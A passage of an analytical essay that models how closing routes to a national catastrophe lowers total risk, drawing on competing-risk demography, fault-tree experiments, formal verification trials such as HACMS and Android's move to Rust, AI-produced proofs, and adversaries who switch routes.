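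A high estimate of total risk can also come from ignorance about the individual threats. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) considers civilisations that face N independent threats, and starts by treating every survival rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each threat. Before any evidence, the chance of surviving all the threats is then one half to the power N, which is 1 in 16 for four threats and about 1 in 1,000 for ten. Removing one threat always doubles the chance, but with ten threats that raises it to only about 1 in 500. A planner who assigns 50% to every threat he knows nothing about will conclude, mostly because of those 50% figures, that no single measure does much good.

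The same rule applies when spending makes a route less likely without closing it. Lowering pᵢ by a small amount lowers the total risk by that amount times Q. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives an example with two catastrophes, which people have a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both is then 0.09 × 0.40 = 0.036 rather than 0.04 × 0.80 = 0.032.

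Elga and colleagues then asked 2,072 participants, across their experiments, to make such choices. In the first experiment, people divided an imaginary $100 million among three independent risks, knowing how likely each disaster was and how much the money would reduce that likelihood. They spread the money more evenly than was best and gave too little to the risks they were least likely to survive. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers whole budgets, each labelled with its expected reduction in total risk, instead of asking them to compare projects one at a time.

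This mistake matters more when the risks are high. One example task had disasters with chances of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leaves less than a 0.1% chance of surviving all three. In an online discussion of the paper, Elga agreed with a commenter that the effect is modest when each risk is below about 10%. If the survival chances are 90% and 99%, a small improvement in the first is worth only 10% more than an equal improvement in the second. For risks of that size, comparing projects one at a time works well enough.

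### Rates per year and competing risks

A country that avoids catastrophe for one decade is still at risk in the next. If the low chances stay the same every decade, the risk over a century becomes high, and closing routes has the same effect as in the high-risk case.

Rates make this easier to follow. At a constant yearly rate *r*, the chance that the catastrophe happens within *t* years is 1 − e^(−rt), so a 0.10 chance over ten years means a rate of about 1.05% a year. The rates of independent routes add up exactly, unlike their probabilities, so closing a route lowers the total by that route's rate, whatever the rates of the others. The average wait until the catastrophe is one divided by the total rate.

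| Routes closed | Total rate per year | Risk over a century | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.59% | 0.925 | 39 years |
| Software | 1.54% | 0.786 | 65 years |
| Software and pathogen | 0.92% | 0.602 | 109 years |
| Software, pathogen and people | 0.51% | 0.401 | 195 years |

The three closures made the average wait for a catastrophe five times as long. This benefit can't be seen from the risk over a thousand years alone, because the unlisted route by itself would bring that risk above 99%.

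Demographers have the same problem, because everyone eventually dies of something. They call the possible causes of death competing risks, since a person dies of whichever comes first. To estimate how much curing a disease would raise life expectancy, they recalculate it as if nobody died of that disease and the death rates from all other causes stayed the same.

Eliminating a leading cause of death adds surprisingly little to life expectancy. Keyfitz (1977), in *What Difference Would It Make If Cancer Were Eradicated*, noted that cancer caused nearly 18% of deaths in the United States, but that eliminating it would have added only 2.265 years, or about 3%, to the life expectancy of American men at 1964 death rates. Later figures are similar. According to *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001* (2013), an American had a 31% chance of dying of heart disease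 and a 22% chance of dying of cancer, but eliminating heart disease would have added almost 4 years of life, and eliminating cancer a little over 3. For Germany, Gandjour (2021), in *The price of curing cancer*, calculated that eliminating cancer would add 3.25 years to life expectancy at birth.

If Americans had died at the same rate at every age, and cancer had caused 18% of deaths at every age, eliminating cancer would have lengthened the average life by about 22%. The actual gain was much smaller because death rates rise steeply with age. Most people who die of cancer are old enough that heart disease or something else would soon have killed them. According to Keyfitz, the value of removing a cause of death depends on how long the people spared will live before another cause kills them. Eliminating tuberculosis lengthened life appreciably because the disease had killed people who would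 otherwise have lived for decades.

The benefit of a cure would look much larger at first than it turned out to be. Keyfitz calculated that if doctors prevented 30,000 cancer deaths in one month, only about 24 of those people would die of something else that month. Other diseases would kill many more of them years later, as they aged. The invented government could likewise overestimate the benefit of its hardening if it judged by the first quiet year. If the other three routes get easier over time, just as death rates rise with age, closing the software route will add fewer than the 26 years in the table.

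Progress against one cause of death can also make another more important. American death rates from cancer fell between 1970 and 2000, which helped people live longer. Yet Beltran-Sanchez, Preston and Canudas-Romo found in *An integrated approach to cause-of-death analysis* that cancer accounted for more lost years of life in 2000 than in 1970. This can happen when deaths from other causes fall, because someone who escapes cancer then has longer to live. The later closures in the invented country gain value for the same reason.

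All these calculations assume that the other rates stay fixed, but those rates can change even when there is no adversary. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the example of dams and levees, which stop most floods but not the largest. People feel safe and build on the flood plain. Floods become rarer, but each one does so much more damage that the average yearly loss is higher than before.

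### Routes that succeed together

Keyfitz assumed that the causes of death are independent, and he thought this made his figures too optimistic. People saved from cancer are probably more likely than others of their age to get heart disease. At the extreme, cancer and heart disease might be different ways that ageing cells fail. Curing one of them would then make little difference, and doctors would do better to work on ageing.

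Routes to catastrophe can also share a cause. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that the invented country enters a terrible decade, perhaps because a war has exhausted its police, hospitals and engineers, and that every open route then leads to catastrophe. Otherwise, the routes are independent and have the same low chances as before, so the risk is 0.228. The total risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.228 = 0.306.

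Closing three of the four routes does not lower the risk in the terrible world, because the fourth still succeeds. The terrible world therefore acts like an extra route with a 0.1 chance of succeeding, which stays open until the government has closed the other four. After three closures the risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, and more than two thirds of it comes from the terrible world. Closing the fourth route too would remove all of the risk.

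Across both worlds, the routes succeed with probabilities of 0.19, 0.154, 0.136 and 0.145. An analyst who puts these correct figures into the product formula, which assumes the routes are independent, would badly overestimate how much the closures reduce risk.

| Routes closed | Risk if the analyst assumes independence | True risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.494 | 0.306 |
| Software | 0.375 | 0.228 |
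| Software and pathogen | 0.261 | 0.179 |
| Software, pathogen and people | 0.145 | 0.145 |

The analyst expects the three closures to lower the risk by 0.349, but they lower it by 0.161. As with Soares's list, the correlation makes the total risk lower than it would be if the routes were independent. It also makes closing only some routes less valuable, because the routes tend to lead to catastrophe in the same decades, when any one open route is enough to cause it.

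Engineers can overlook a shared cause of failure even in systems designed to be independent. The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core. As Slovic and colleagues describe, the electrical cables controlling its safety systems ran too close together, and a single fire damaged all five. Barriers on different routes can also fail together, for instance if the screening of DNA orders and the vetting of power station staff both depend on one overstretched ministry.

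When much of the risk has a common cause, working on that cause may be better than closing another route. In the invented country, halving the chance of the terrible world would lower the risk by 0.039 before any closures and by 0.048 after three. Closing the route through people as the third closure lowers it by only 0.034.

### Routes that nobody listed

The invented example gives the unlisted route a chance of 0.05, but real planners would have to guess that number. In an experiment published in 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found that people guess badly when they see a list that seems complete.

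Researchers showed college students a fault tree of the reasons a car might fail to start. One group saw the full tree, which had six main branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh labelled "All Other Problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six main branches removed. The researchers told everyone that the categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities, and asked them to estimate how many of every 100 starting failures belonged under each branch.

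A student who noticed the gap should have moved the missing failures to "All Other Problems", but students moved few of them, according to Slovic and colleagues' figures.

| Who saw a shortened tree | "Other" on the full tree | What "other" should have become | What it became |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students, without starting, ignition and mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students, without battery, fuel and engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
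| Mechanics, without starting, ignition and mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Students given the first shortened tree moved only about a sixth of the missing failures to the catch-all category and gave most of the rest to the branches they could still see. A second study repeated the result and also found that people who saw a shortened tree thought the car less likely to fail at all. That error is more worrying for a government, because leaving out routes makes the whole danger look smaller.

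The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics transferred about 40% of the missing failures. But there were only 29 mechanics, 13 with the full tree and 16 with the shortened one. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject still made the error, but a smaller one.

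The original researchers attributed the result to availability, the tendency to judge something as likely when examples come easily to mind. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation against two others, ambiguity and credibility. Credibility matters for how far the result applies to real planning, because a student may reasonably assume that whoever drew the tree would have included something as obvious as the battery. The original researchers had deliberately hidden some of the largest branches, whereas a competent planner is more likely to miss obscure ones. So the experiment gives good reason to think people underestimate what is missing from a list, but its percentages are not suitable for correcting an estimate of catastrophic risk.

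### Making an allowance

A threat model that omits unlisted routes treats their probability as zero. With the low chances, the three listed routes have a combined risk of 0.188. Planners using this model would calculate that closing all three eliminates the risk, when it leaves 0.05. If they instead allowed 0.02 for unlisted routes, they would calculate that the closures removed 90% of the risk, when the true figure is 78%.

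Let *u* be the chance that an unlisted route succeeds, and *L* the combined risk from the listed ones. If the two are independent, the total risk is 1 − (1 − *L*)(1 − *u*), and closing every listed route removes *L* × (1 − *u*). The total risk cannot fall below *u* unless closing a listed route also happens to block an unlisted one. The benefit of every closure is also multiplied by 1 − *u*, because some of the catastrophes it would otherwise prevent still happen by an unlisted route. This reduces the benefit by only 5% with the low chances, where *u* is 0.05, and by half with the high chances, where *u* is 0.5.

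The allowance doesn't change which listed route the government should close first, since it shrinks all the gains by the same proportion. It matters more for deciding how much to spend on listed routes in total, and how much to keep for measures that would help whatever happened, such as stores of food and water.

A record of past failures can sometimes suggest how much risk a list of causes leaves out. Slovic and colleagues report that about 1 in 300 new dams failed when the reservoir was first filled, although engineers typically didn't calculate a probability of failure. If an engineer's list of causes for a new dam added up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, the record would suggest that the list missed nearly all of the risk, unless there was good reason to think this dam much safer than the others. There is no such record for catastrophes that kill a large part of a country's population.

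More analysis doesn't necessarily fill the gap. The US government spent millions of dollars on its 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the chance that a reactor core would melt. A committee that reviewed the study three years later was certain that it had understated its margins of error, but couldn't work out by how much.

Planners also need to say what the allowance covers. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* raises this problem with the separate estimates that Ord, a philosopher, gave for different threats to humanity's future. His discussion of AI concentrates on a system that seizes control, but he also mentions a gradual handover of power to AI systems and deliberate misuse by people, and it is unclear which of these his AI estimate includes. If a reader wrongly assumes that it includes all of them, some routes will be missing from both the listed figures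 and the allowance.

A proof has the same limit as any other closure. Suppose ordinary testing and repair had already cut the chance of a software catastrophe in the invented country from 0.10 to 0.01, which would lower the total risk from 0.228 to 0.151 if the other low chances stayed the same. A perfect proof would remove the remaining 0.01 and lower the total to 0.143. It would reduce the risk by much more if the true chance were higher than 0.01, as it could easily be when testers are less skilled than the attackers. But the reduction could never exceed the software route's true chance of success multiplied by the chance that every other route, including the unlisted one, would have failed.

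## What a proof closes and what it leaves open

In the calculations so far, hardening the invented country's control systems lowered the chance of a software catastrophe from 0.10 to zero. A real proof wouldn't lower it quite to zero, because it makes a break-in impossible only under stated assumptions, and an adversary can attack those assumptions.

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but mathematics can't settle whether the specification describes what people need.

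Both gaps can appear in the program with a hundred slots of memory. The programmer wrote "at most 100" instead of "at most 99", so the program departed from its specification, and the attempt at a proof exposed the mistake. Suppose he corrects it and completes the proof, but another engineer has been using slot 99 to count failed logins, so that the computer locks after five wrong passwords. The proof is correct, but the specification lets users write to slot 99, so an adversary can set the count back to zero after every fourth guess and keep guessing until he gets in.

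### Side channels

Most specifications cover only the results a program computes. Running a program also takes time, uses power and gives off heat and radio waves. An adversary may be able to measure these and learn information that leaks through them, which is called a side channel.

Suppose a program compares a typed password with the correct one, letter by letter, and stops at the first wrong letter. A proof shows that it meets its specification, which is to accept the correct password and refuse everything else. If the password is eight lowercase letters, there are 26⁸ possibilities, or about 209 billion. But the program takes slightly longer to refuse a guess with the right first letter, because it goes on to check the second. An adversary who can time it precisely can try all 26 first letters, keep the slowest, and repeat this for each position, finding the password in at most 26 ×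 8 = 208 guesses.

The programmer can make the program compare all eight letters every time and add a requirement that its running time not depend on the password. This deals with timing, but the program's power use could still reveal the password. Somebody has to think of each physical effect, model it and write it into the specification, so a side channel that nobody considered stays open, just as an unlisted route to catastrophe does.

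Security engineers often compare layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but an attack gets through only if the holes line up. A mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification, but the whole system also depends on hardware, unproved programs, users, and the specification itself, which may be wrong. Verification is therefore better treated as one more imperfect layer, to use alongside monitoring and backups.

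The specialists consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also saw formal verification as one measure among many. More than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society helped to rank work on AI security by importance, and formal verification of security properties came ninth, well behind sharing information about incidents and deterring other states from theft and sabotage.

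### Whether anyone can prove things about biology

Three of the invented country's four routes don't involve breaking into a computer, so it matters how much proofs can cover besides software. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted proofs for DNA synthesis machines and drones too. The argument that strong guarantees of that kind are unattainable, at least for now, has five premises.

Proofs are about symbols, so they can't rule out physical failures. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could show that the software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but not that the rover would land, or that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis, software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect verification would still leave about four fifths of it.

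The most worrying dangers are too complex to model. To prove an unfamiliar DNA sequence harmless, somebody would have to predict its effects over several years on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers simulated one deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, which was about as much as anyone could manage.

A model also needs data about starting conditions. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping a piece of human brain about a millionth the size of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 million gigabytes. Even a perfect theory of the brain would be of little use for predicting what a particular person will do without data of this kind.

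The premise about AI is that its help will come too late. AI may become excellent at finding proofs, but the missing parts are the models and the data. An AI that could supply them might already be the danger people wanted the proofs to prevent.

Finally, somebody has to check that the actual machine matches the one described in the proof. Anyone can check a proof on a laptop, but to check that a synthesiser has no hidden circuits or manufacturing defects, an inspector has to take it apart, and do so again whenever somebody has had a chance to alter it.

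The main reply is that engineers can design systems that people can prove safe, rather than try to verify whatever machines happen to exist. Tegmark and Omohundro take this approach. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, but a programmer who wants a proof can avoid writing programs for which the question is hard.

Some facts about a physical system can be proved without simulating it. A weight on a spring has energy ½mv² + ½kx², where *m* is its mass, *v* its speed, *k* the stiffness of the spring and *x* the distance from its resting position. Without friction or outside pushes, this energy keeps its starting value *E*. The first term can't be negative, so *x* can never exceed √(2E/k). Human brains and large neural networks probably have no property that makes proofs about them this easy.

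A designer can make a DNA synthesiser check whether a sequence has been approved, which is easier than checking whether it is dangerous. The synthesiser makes a sequence only if it comes with a valid digital signature, a code that only an approved body can produce, and it erases its secret keys if anybody tampers with the machine. But a committee still has to decide which sequences to sign, and its members can make mistakes or believe a lie.

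The other reply is to aim only for secure infrastructure, meaning software without holes, messages that nobody can forge and hardware that resists tampering. Security against attack is much easier to specify than harmlessness. A programmer can prove that no input makes his program overwrite its own memory. To prove that it can't harm any other program, he would need an exact description of every system it might reach, because one of its ordinary messages could set off an undiscovered bug in some distant database.

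Even if an AI could prove that its bridge design complies with engineering rules written in a formal language, the proof wouldn't guarantee that the bridge is safe. Bridges that follow the present rules rarely collapse, partly because engineers want them to stand. A designer who wanted a collapse could look for a case that the rule-writers never considered. Rules that could withstand such a designer would have to be much stricter.

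The sceptical case seems right about biology. It is much weaker against the modest proposal, because proving that a grid controller ignores malformed commands doesn't require a model of a human cell. In the invented country, verification could therefore close most of the software route and obstruct one way of obtaining DNA, but it would offer little protection against bribery.

### Attacks on a verified helicopter

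The American military research agency DARPA tested verified software against professional attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the threat model. Attackers knew everything about a vehicle's design and source code but had no physical access to it, and the researchers assumed the hardware was correct.

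The attacking team first had six weeks to study the original vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. One was an ordinary quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors. The attackers cut off its operator in mid-flight, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

The defenders then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. They proved that the new software was memory-safe, which rules out buffer overflows and similar errors. They also proved that it would ignore any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials, and that any valid message reaching the quadcopter would eventually take effect. (An enemy could still jam the radio so that no message arrived.) The attackers had another six weeks, again with full access to the source code, and failed to break in.

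In a harder test, the researchers used seL4, the small operating-system core from ARIA's example, to divide one of the quadcopter's computers into two compartments. One held the verified, security-critical code, and the other held an unverified camera program. The attackers were given full administrator rights in the camera's compartment. After six weeks, they could destroy the camera program but could not get out of its compartment or disturb the flight. They also failed against Boeing's Little Bird helicopter. DARPA later repeated the attack while the helicopter was flying with two test pilots on board.

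The compartments made the work practical. The researchers verified the code that separated the camera program from the flight controls, which protected the controls from every bug in the program, including bugs nobody had found. A defender with a lot of old software can do something similar without proving all of it correct.

DARPA writes that nobody has yet hacked the system. The attackers' final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), credits the defenders with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack" but lists weaknesses that remained at the end. Fisher and colleagues had described a demonstration in which malware from a disloyal maintenance worker couldn't make the helicopter leave its permitted area. But Draper's team found a way to get one of the programme's aircraft across such a boundary, because the specification didn't match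 what its designers wanted. The team could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because the designers had a poor model of how fast it could slow down.

Other weaknesses were in communications, much of which the programme had left out of its scope. Some users also misunderstood the verification tools and thought they had guarantees that they didn't. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* makes a similar mistake when it describes formal methods as proving the absence of bugs. They prove that a program follows its specification, but much can still go wrong, as it did when the aircraft crossed its boundary.

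HACMS is good evidence that formally verified software can withstand skilled remote attackers who have six weeks and the source code. It is much weaker evidence that such software can withstand a state that can work on the problem for years or alter a chip before delivery.

### Android's memory-safety flaws

A compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, can provide a narrower guarantee with much less effort. The compiler for a memory-safe language such as Rust rejects many dangerous programs and adds checks to others. If the hundred-slot program were written in Rust, sending it the number 100 would stop the program instead of overwriting the password check. But the guarantee covers only memory errors, so a memory-safe program could still accept every password.

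Google began moving new Android code to memory-safe languages around 2019. The counts below come from Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) and a 2024 Google update. The last column is approximate because it is derived from the other two.

| Year | Memory-safety flaws | Share of all flaws | Other flaws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | about 70 |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% | about 150 |
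| 2024 | 36 | 24% | about 115 |

Google projected Android's 2024 count of memory-safety vulnerabilities from the 27 counted by September. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

Memory-safety flaws in Android fell by 84% between 2019 and 2024, but total flaws fell by only about half, because Google recorded more flaws of other kinds. Those may have increased because Android had more code, or because people who look for flaws turned their attention to them. The counts alone don't show which explanation is right.

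The total may understate the benefit, since memory-safety flaws are unusually dangerous. In 2022 they made up 36% of Android's flaws but 86% of the critical ones. Over the previous few years, they made up 78% of the Android flaws confirmed to have been used in attacks.

Google infers that the overall risk has fallen, which is plausible, but these figures count flaws and don't show how many attacks occurred or how many phones attackers broke into. One flaw can be enough to break into thousands of phones, and an attacker who needs only one may do just as well with 150 to choose from as with 290.

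Android achieved this while leaving most of its old code in place. Old code tends to have fewer flaws because people have had time to find and fix them. If flaws last 2.5 years on average and disappear at a constant rate, five-year-old code has about 14% (e^(−5/2.5)) of the flaws it had when new. So once programmers stop adding flaws in new code, the total falls as people keep fixing the old code.

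The compiler's guarantee has failed at least once. Rust lets programmers mark code as "unsafe" and take responsibility for some of the checks themselves, and about 4% of Android's Rust code is marked this way. Vander Stoep describes a buffer overflow in such code, which engineers caught before public release. The overflow would have crashed the program instead of letting an attacker in, because Android also surrounds some blocks of memory with forbidden areas.

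That was the only potential memory-safety flaw that anyone had found in about five million lines of Rust. Vander Stoep puts the historical rate for C and C++ at about 1,000 per million lines. That is about 5,000 times the Rust rate, although the Rust figure rests on a single flaw, and people have had much longer to search the older C and C++ code.

### Cheap proofs and difficult specifications

Writing the proof used to be the laborious part of verification, as it was for seL4. Fisher and colleagues say that proof was about 480,000 lines long, or 48 lines for every line of the program, and cite a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods.

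AI agents now write much longer proofs in days or weeks. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, with only occasional directions from a researcher. The proof has 13 million lines in Lean, a programming language for proofs. In October 2026, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. The original proof took mathematicians about 15,000 pages. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce the Lean version, which has about 43.1 million lines.

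In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that the checking revealed a mistake people had missed in one of the published arguments. They replaced that argument with a different one.

The sceptical premise that AI will help too late now looks wrong about finding proofs, even though a line of Lean isn't equivalent to a line of seL4's proof and a theorem isn't a program. The premise could still be right about models of biology and human behaviour, since neither of these achievements required such a model.

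Theorems are also unusually easy to specify. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Mathematicians agree on what that means, and Anthropic could compare its statement of the theorem with the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. No library contains the correct specification for a particular water company's pumps.

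Even within software, some specifications are much harder to write than others. One sentence can explain that a compiler should produce a program that behaves like the original. Fisher and colleagues point out that nobody can describe the correct behaviour of an operating-system core so briefly. They also advise against verifying existing code, partly because engineers first have to work out from the code and its documentation what it should do. Most power and water systems run on existing code.

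AI can help draft specifications and look for behaviour that a draft permits but the owners would hate. This could find many mistakes, but finding none wouldn't prove that none remain. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work and remaining danger will therefore be in the specification. Each of ARIA's development cycles includes a week of attacks, which is one way to look for errors there.

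### Assumptions that fail

CompCert, a compiler for the language C, comes with a proof that its translations are faithful. In 2011 John Regehr reported on a tool that had found 325 bugs in C compilers, including some in CompCert, by testing them with random programs, as Fisher and colleagues recount. CompCert's bugs were in an unverified first stage and in its model of the hardware, both of which the proof assumed to be correct. Regehr's team found no errors in CompCert's verified middle stages in about six processor-years of testing, but they found middle-stage errors in every other compiler they tested.

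The verified part of CompCert held up well, and the bugs were in places where the proof relied on unproved assumptions. CompCert's developers later repaired and verified the first stage. However, an adversary can also read a proof's list of assumptions to learn where to look for bugs.

Proofs about secure communication depend heavily on the assumption that nobody can forge credentials. The HACMS quadcopter, for example, ignored messages without valid credentials, but that wouldn't protect it from an attacker who could forge them. Cryptographers can often prove that forging a message would be as hard as solving some mathematical problem, but they generally can't prove that the problem is hard. They believe it is because many clever people have failed to find a fast way to solve it.

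AI is beginning to test that belief. RSA, a widely used cryptographic system, is secure only if it is hard to find the two primes that were multiplied to make a large number. In September 2026 Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to do this for an 896-bit challenge number, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude*. He said that many organisations with large fleets of processors could now break 1024-bit keys. Claude's agents made existing software run faster, so the result doesn't refute the assumption that factoring is hard in general, but it does mean that people need larger keys. In a joint statement that December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to their findings about weaknesses in cryptography, though they saw no immediate threat to the public.

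If one of these assumptions proved false, that could undermine many proofs at once. A power station may check the digital signatures on its commands using the same mathematics that a DNA synthesiser uses to check those on its orders. Discovering a way to forge these signatures could then both reopen a route to catastrophe through software and make dangerous DNA easier to obtain.

### The chance that stays with a closed route

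Suppose there is a 5% chance that the invented government's proof rests on a false assumption that an adversary can exploit. If it does, the software route is as dangerous as it was before the hardening. The overall chance of a catastrophe through software is therefore 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005.

With the low chances from before, all three of the other routes fail with probability 0.857. If the chance through software is ε, the total risk is therefore:

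```
total risk = 1 − (1 − ε) × 0.857 = 0.143 + 0.857 × ε
```

| Chance that the assumptions fail | Chance through software | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.143 |
| 5% | 0.005 | 0.147 |
| 20% | 0.02 | 0.160 |
| No hardening | 0.10 | 0.228 |

Even a proof with a 20% chance of failing provides 80% of the benefit of a perfect one, as long as the government keeps its other defences. If it dismissed the staff who watch for intruders because the proof made them seem unnecessary, a failed assumption might give adversaries a 0.5 chance of success. With a proof that had a 5% chance of failing, the software route would then contribute 0.025 and the total risk would be 0.164, which is higher than if the government relied on the more doubtful proof and kept the staff.

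The chance of catastrophe that remains through a closed route matters more as other routes close. With only the software route closed, its remaining 0.005 accounts for about 3% of the total risk. If the government also closed the routes through pathogens and people, and a 0.005 chance of catastrophe remained through each of the three, the total would be 0.064, compared with 0.05 if the three closures were perfect. More than a fifth of the risk would then come from closed routes. Early on, the government would usually do better to close another route than to keep rechecking the first proof, but after several closures it should spend more on testing the assumptions behind those closures.

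## How risk falls when an adversary can switch routes

Each of the four groups that threatened the invented country knew only one route, so closing that route stopped the group. An adversary that knows several routes can switch to another. Zhuang and Bier (2007) argue that this makes defending against attackers fundamentally different from defending against natural disasters.

To allow for choice, suppose each route has a difficulty, a single number that combines the money, time and skill needed to complete it. Assume for now that completing a route always causes the catastrophe, that a route's difficulty is the same for all adversaries, and that they know which routes are open and care only about causing the catastrophe. Each adversary will then take the easiest open route, if it has the resources to complete it.

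### The cheapest open route

In the invented country, software intrusion requires 1 unit of resources, the pathogen 3, and recruiting or deceiving people 4. The unlisted route, which the adversaries know about but the planners don't, requires 10. Every adversary has at least 1 unit, and the share with at least *x* units is 1/*x*, so half have at least 2 and one in a hundred has at least 100.

Let *m* be the cost of the cheapest open route. As with Schneier's safe, an adversary needs only *m* to cause the catastrophe, so closing a route that costs more than *m* doesn't reduce the risk by itself. Closing the cheapest route raises *m* to the cost of the next cheapest.

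| Routes closed | Cheapest open route | Its cost | Share of adversaries able to pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Software | 1 | 100% |
| Pathogen only | Software | 1 | 100% |
| Software | Pathogen | 3 | 33% |
| Software and pathogen | People | 4 | 25% |
| Software, pathogen and people | Unlisted | 10 | 10% |

Closing the software route cuts the number of capable adversaries to a third. Closing the pathogen route as well cuts it only to a quarter, because recruiting people costs just a little more than making a pathogen. If the government closed only the pathogen route, nothing would change, since everybody would have used software anyway. Closing both the pathogen and people routes would also change nothing while the software route stayed open, but then closing the software route would cut the number of capable adversaries from 100% to 10%.

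To turn these shares into a risk, suppose there are 60 hostile groups, and each group capable of using an open route has an independent 0.5% chance of doing so in the next ten years. The risk of catastrophe is then 1 − 0.995⁶⁰, or about 0.26. Closing the software route leaves 20 capable groups and a risk of 0.095. Closing the pathogen route as well leaves 15 groups and a risk of 0.072, and closing the people route too leaves 6 and a risk of 0.030.

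This calculation treats rich groups as no more likely to attack than poor ones. An adversary with resources of 100 has enough to use any of the routes, so none of these closures stops it. If most of the danger came from one such adversary, perhaps a hostile state, the risk would hardly fall.

An adversary's slack is its resources minus the minimum needed to use any open route. A closure stops the adversary only if it raises that minimum by more than the slack. A group with resources of 3.5 starts with a slack of 2.5. Closing the software route raises the minimum by 2, which leaves the group a slack of 0.5, so it can still act. Then closing the pathogen route raises the minimum by another 1, which stops the group. The adversary with resources of 100 starts with a slack of 99 and still has 90 after all three closures.

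The effect of closing a route therefore depends on how resources are spread among adversaries. If every adversary had resources of exactly 3.5, closing the software route would stop none of them, and then closing the pathogen route would stop them all. The 1/*x* rule is an assumption chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

*Defense Against Shortest Path Attacks* (Miller, Shafi and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of model for a different problem, in which an attacker cuts links in a network to force traffic onto a path of its choice. In the model, an attack happens whenever the attacker's solution fits its budget, and the defender knows only how likely various budgets are. In one small example, the defender publishes slightly false distances, which raises the number of links the attacker has to cut from one to three. This stops attackers who can cut only one or two links, but an attacker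 who can cut three still goes ahead, and disrupts the network more than it would have by cutting one. A closure in the invented country could likewise increase the harm if the pathogen killed more people than the blackout would have.

### What an adversary loses by switching

The substitution cost is the extra money, skill or time an adversary needs when it switches routes, plus any secrecy or chance of success it loses. The table shows this cost only as the difference between two prices, but some of its parts depend on when the government closes the route.

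The adversary first has to find another route and check that it would work. Someone who has spent years studying the control systems of power stations may not know how to obtain a pathogen, or which of the methods described online are nonsense. This part of switching can suddenly become easier for everybody if one group succeeds and others learn how.

The new route may also need different skills and equipment. *Automatic Selection of Protections to Mitigate Risks Against Software Applications* (Canavese, Regano and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that chooses defences for a program whose attackers fully control the computer it runs on. The tool rates each step of an attack by its complexity, the minimum skill it requires, and whether tools for it exist and are easy to use. It then picks the defences that make the attacker's best remaining path as difficult as possible. These ratings would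 suit other kinds of attack too, although an adversary with money can often hire people who already have the skills.

An adversary may lose what it has already spent on a route that is closed. Suppose a group starts with 3.2 and has spent 0.8 preparing to break into the control systems when the government closes that route. It has 2.4 left and can't afford the pathogen. If the government had announced the closure before the group spent anything, the group could have afforded the pathogen and would have switched to it. Some preparation carries over to other routes, however. For example, a map of the electricity network is as useful for bribing its engineers as for hacking it.

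Starting again also gives the police another chance to notice. If they have a 30% chance of discovering each project before it is complete, a group that carries out one project has a 70% chance of staying hidden. A group that has to abandon a nearly complete project and carry out another has a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7). Designers of physical security try to increase this exposure. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, recommend layers of protection partly because they make an adversary less certain about the system and force it to prepare more.

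The new route may be less likely to work. Suppose each software attempt costs 1 and succeeds half the time, while each pathogen attempt costs 3 and succeeds one time in five. An adversary that can keep trying pays an average of 2 per success with software and 15 with pathogens, which is 7.5 times as much even though each attempt costs only three times as much. If an adversary would be caught after one failure, switching cuts its chance of success from 50% to 20%, however much money it has.

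The route an adversary switches to may suit its aims less well. Bier's *Choosing What to Protect* (2005), a summary of research on defending against terrorists, gives the example of attackers who might refuse to use smallpox because the epidemic could reach their own communities. Such a group may still be willing to cut off a country's electricity.

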